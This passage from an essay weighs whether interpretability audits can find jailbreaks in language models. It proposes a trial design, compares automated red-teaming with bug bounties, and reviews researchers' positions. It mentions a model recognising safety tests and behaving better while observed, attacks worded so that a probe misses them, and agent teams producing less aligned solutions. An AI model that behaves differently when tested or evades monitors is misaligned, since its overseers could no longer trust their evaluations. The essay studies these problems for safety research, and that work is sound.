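Earlier audits gave the auditors help they would not normally have. Marks and colleagues planted the objective their teams were looking for, and the Turing team supplied a clean model alongside the poisoned one. A fairer trial would use an ordinary model shortly before its release, with whatever failures training left in it. The auditors would receive the model's weights, but no clean version for comparison and no reports of known failures.

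The auditors would submit a sealed list of predicted jailbreaks before wider testing began. Each entry would include a prompt, or a rule precise enough for a stranger to write prompts from, and the share of those prompts expected to succeed. Otherwise, an entry such as "role-play" would match a large share of the jailbreaks that people report. The auditors would also name the kinds of input they consider free of failures. A second team, with the same budget but no access to the weights, would submit its own list. Testers and users would then have six months to find failures in the usual way.

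Suppose people later find 40 kinds of failure. The team with the weights listed 25, 15 of which work when tested. Ten of those 15 are among the 40, but the team without the weights had already listed eight of the ten. Reading the weights therefore added two of the 40, plus five working failures that nobody else had found. Those five are the most valuable result, and the trial would miss them if it counted only matches with later discoveries. If six of the 40 involve inputs that the auditors had declared free of failures, their claim of coverage is false, however good the rest of the list is.

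If the auditor is a language model, the test would need a further control, because the auditor has probably read about hundreds of jailbreaks and could write a respectable list without opening the weights file. The organizers should also give it a different model's weights, labeled with the original model's name. If the list it writes from those scores as well as the list it writes from the real weights, the auditor got nothing useful from the real weights.

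Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with people who had entered its bug bounties between April and September 2026, using eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter, and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. A slow weight-level audit would therefore have to find something that such a system misses to be worth doing.

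The comparison used weaknesses that nobody had planted, and outsiders had searched for them independently. But Anthropic judged its own system and has not yet published the details. The comparison also measured which side had the best attack, so it does not show what share of the weaknesses either side found.

### Amodei's deadline and Anthropic's later goals

In 2025, Amodei was convinced by progress in tracing circuits and by the hidden-objective game that the field was close to a breakthrough. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including weaknesses to jailbreaks, and he would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027, which is much less than blocking all jailbreaks.

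Anthropic's later commitments are more modest. In May 2026, Anthropic promised in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to assess its models' alignment systematically by 1 October. The assessments would use interpretability, and Anthropic would check its methods on intentionally misaligned models. On 19 October, the company reported that interpretability had become "an important part" of these assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. But the company had done less testing with intentionally misaligned models than it had planned, and it retired the goal in its current form while it considers which goals work best for alignment.

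Neither version of the roadmap mentions the 2027 target. Both list red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence as ways to assess the threat of jailbreaks, but not inspecting the weights.

Amodei still thinks it matters to look inside models, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can see what it is doing internally. In 2025 he called AI progress inexorable and wanted interpretability to catch up. He now argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

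### Nanda's case for partial evidence

Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now expects that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor testing will provide them for AI far more capable than people. One of his reasons is that it is hard to prove a model has no harmful mechanisms. An auditor may find one, but failing to find one shows little, because nobody knows whether understanding 90 per cent of a model, or even 99.99 per cent, would be enough. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move to work they can check on today's models.

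The team's leading example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. A partial understanding of the model was therefore enough to correct a misleading test result, but the researchers still needed test prompts, and the method did not identify other failures.

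In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes and said that safety needs "a portfolio of different things". The pharmacy could use a probe to detect suspicious requests, a second language model to read conversations, and regular red-teaming. If each missed a tenth of attacks and their misses were independent, all three would miss one attack in a thousand. However, they may well miss the same attacks. For example, a request worded so that it keeps the harmful-request feature's activation low could also get past a probe that reads similar activations.

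Some researchers still aim for full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher who worked on weight-sparse models, argues that the field is making good progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on. DeepMind's team does not rule out success but wants to judge such work by its results on practical tasks. Researchers achieved one such result when they used a sparse circuit to predict a bracket mistake, although the model was tiny.

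### Whether a short explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott's deeper objection is that complex systems may not reduce to mechanisms people can follow. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast the weather by tracing every molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person could understand might fill a paragraph. They argue that if such a short explanation were possible, the model itself could probably be far simpler.

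They also cite the poor track record of interpretability methods. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced the classifier's layers with random values. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but on another dataset it responded to quite different sentences.

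The argument about length applies mainly to explanations of a whole model for human readers. A jailbreak search doesn't need such an explanation. A computer could search a much longer account for the training-form failure, which can be stated in one sentence. The argument about edge cases is harder to answer, because the failure may depend on the details that a manageable account leaves out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. They report that it has made models more honest and more robust to attacks. They also note that an MRI scan shows which brain areas are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron, so Amodei's comparison fits their approach better than his. Representation engineering may well be the better way to make failures rarer. But like other activation-level methods, it depends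 on the prompts researchers choose, so it would not produce a list of the remaining jailbreaks either.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* instead draws a comparison with software engineering, in which people must be able to understand, edit and debug what they build. The company wants to find problems when they arise, trace them to their causes and edit them out. Anthropic's work on the language-switching fault gives reason to hope that researchers can trace causes, but not that they can find problems that have yet to appear in a model's answers.

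### What automated researchers could change

These judgements could change if AI systems do most of the research. Nanda makes an explicit exception for this possibility because he does not feel able to predict what a huge number of automated researchers would achieve. They might, for instance, inspect every feature of a model in detail. Barez's agenda already calls for agents that form and test hypotheses about a model's internals.

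Some evidence suggests that automated research works. Anthropic's blog reports that agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, a testing organization, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours.

But the agents in Anthropic's experiment could measure how well their trained models performed. Agents looking for unknown jailbreaks can check each candidate they find, but they can't measure how many they missed. Without something like the six-month trial, they could keep producing longer and more convincing lists while overlooking the same failures.

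Extra labour would help most with finding a model's parts, tracing their interactions and searching for prompts. People would still have to decide what counts as forbidden, and to trust a claim about how much the search had covered, based on more work than they could check. Anthropic's researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents, which is a reason to be cautious about giving such a team an audit.

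Automation would also speed up the development of the models that need auditing. In 2025, Amodei feared that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready. If agents made the pharmacy chain's audit ten times faster but the chain also replaced its chatbot ten times as often, each audit would still take up the same share of the chatbot's time in use.
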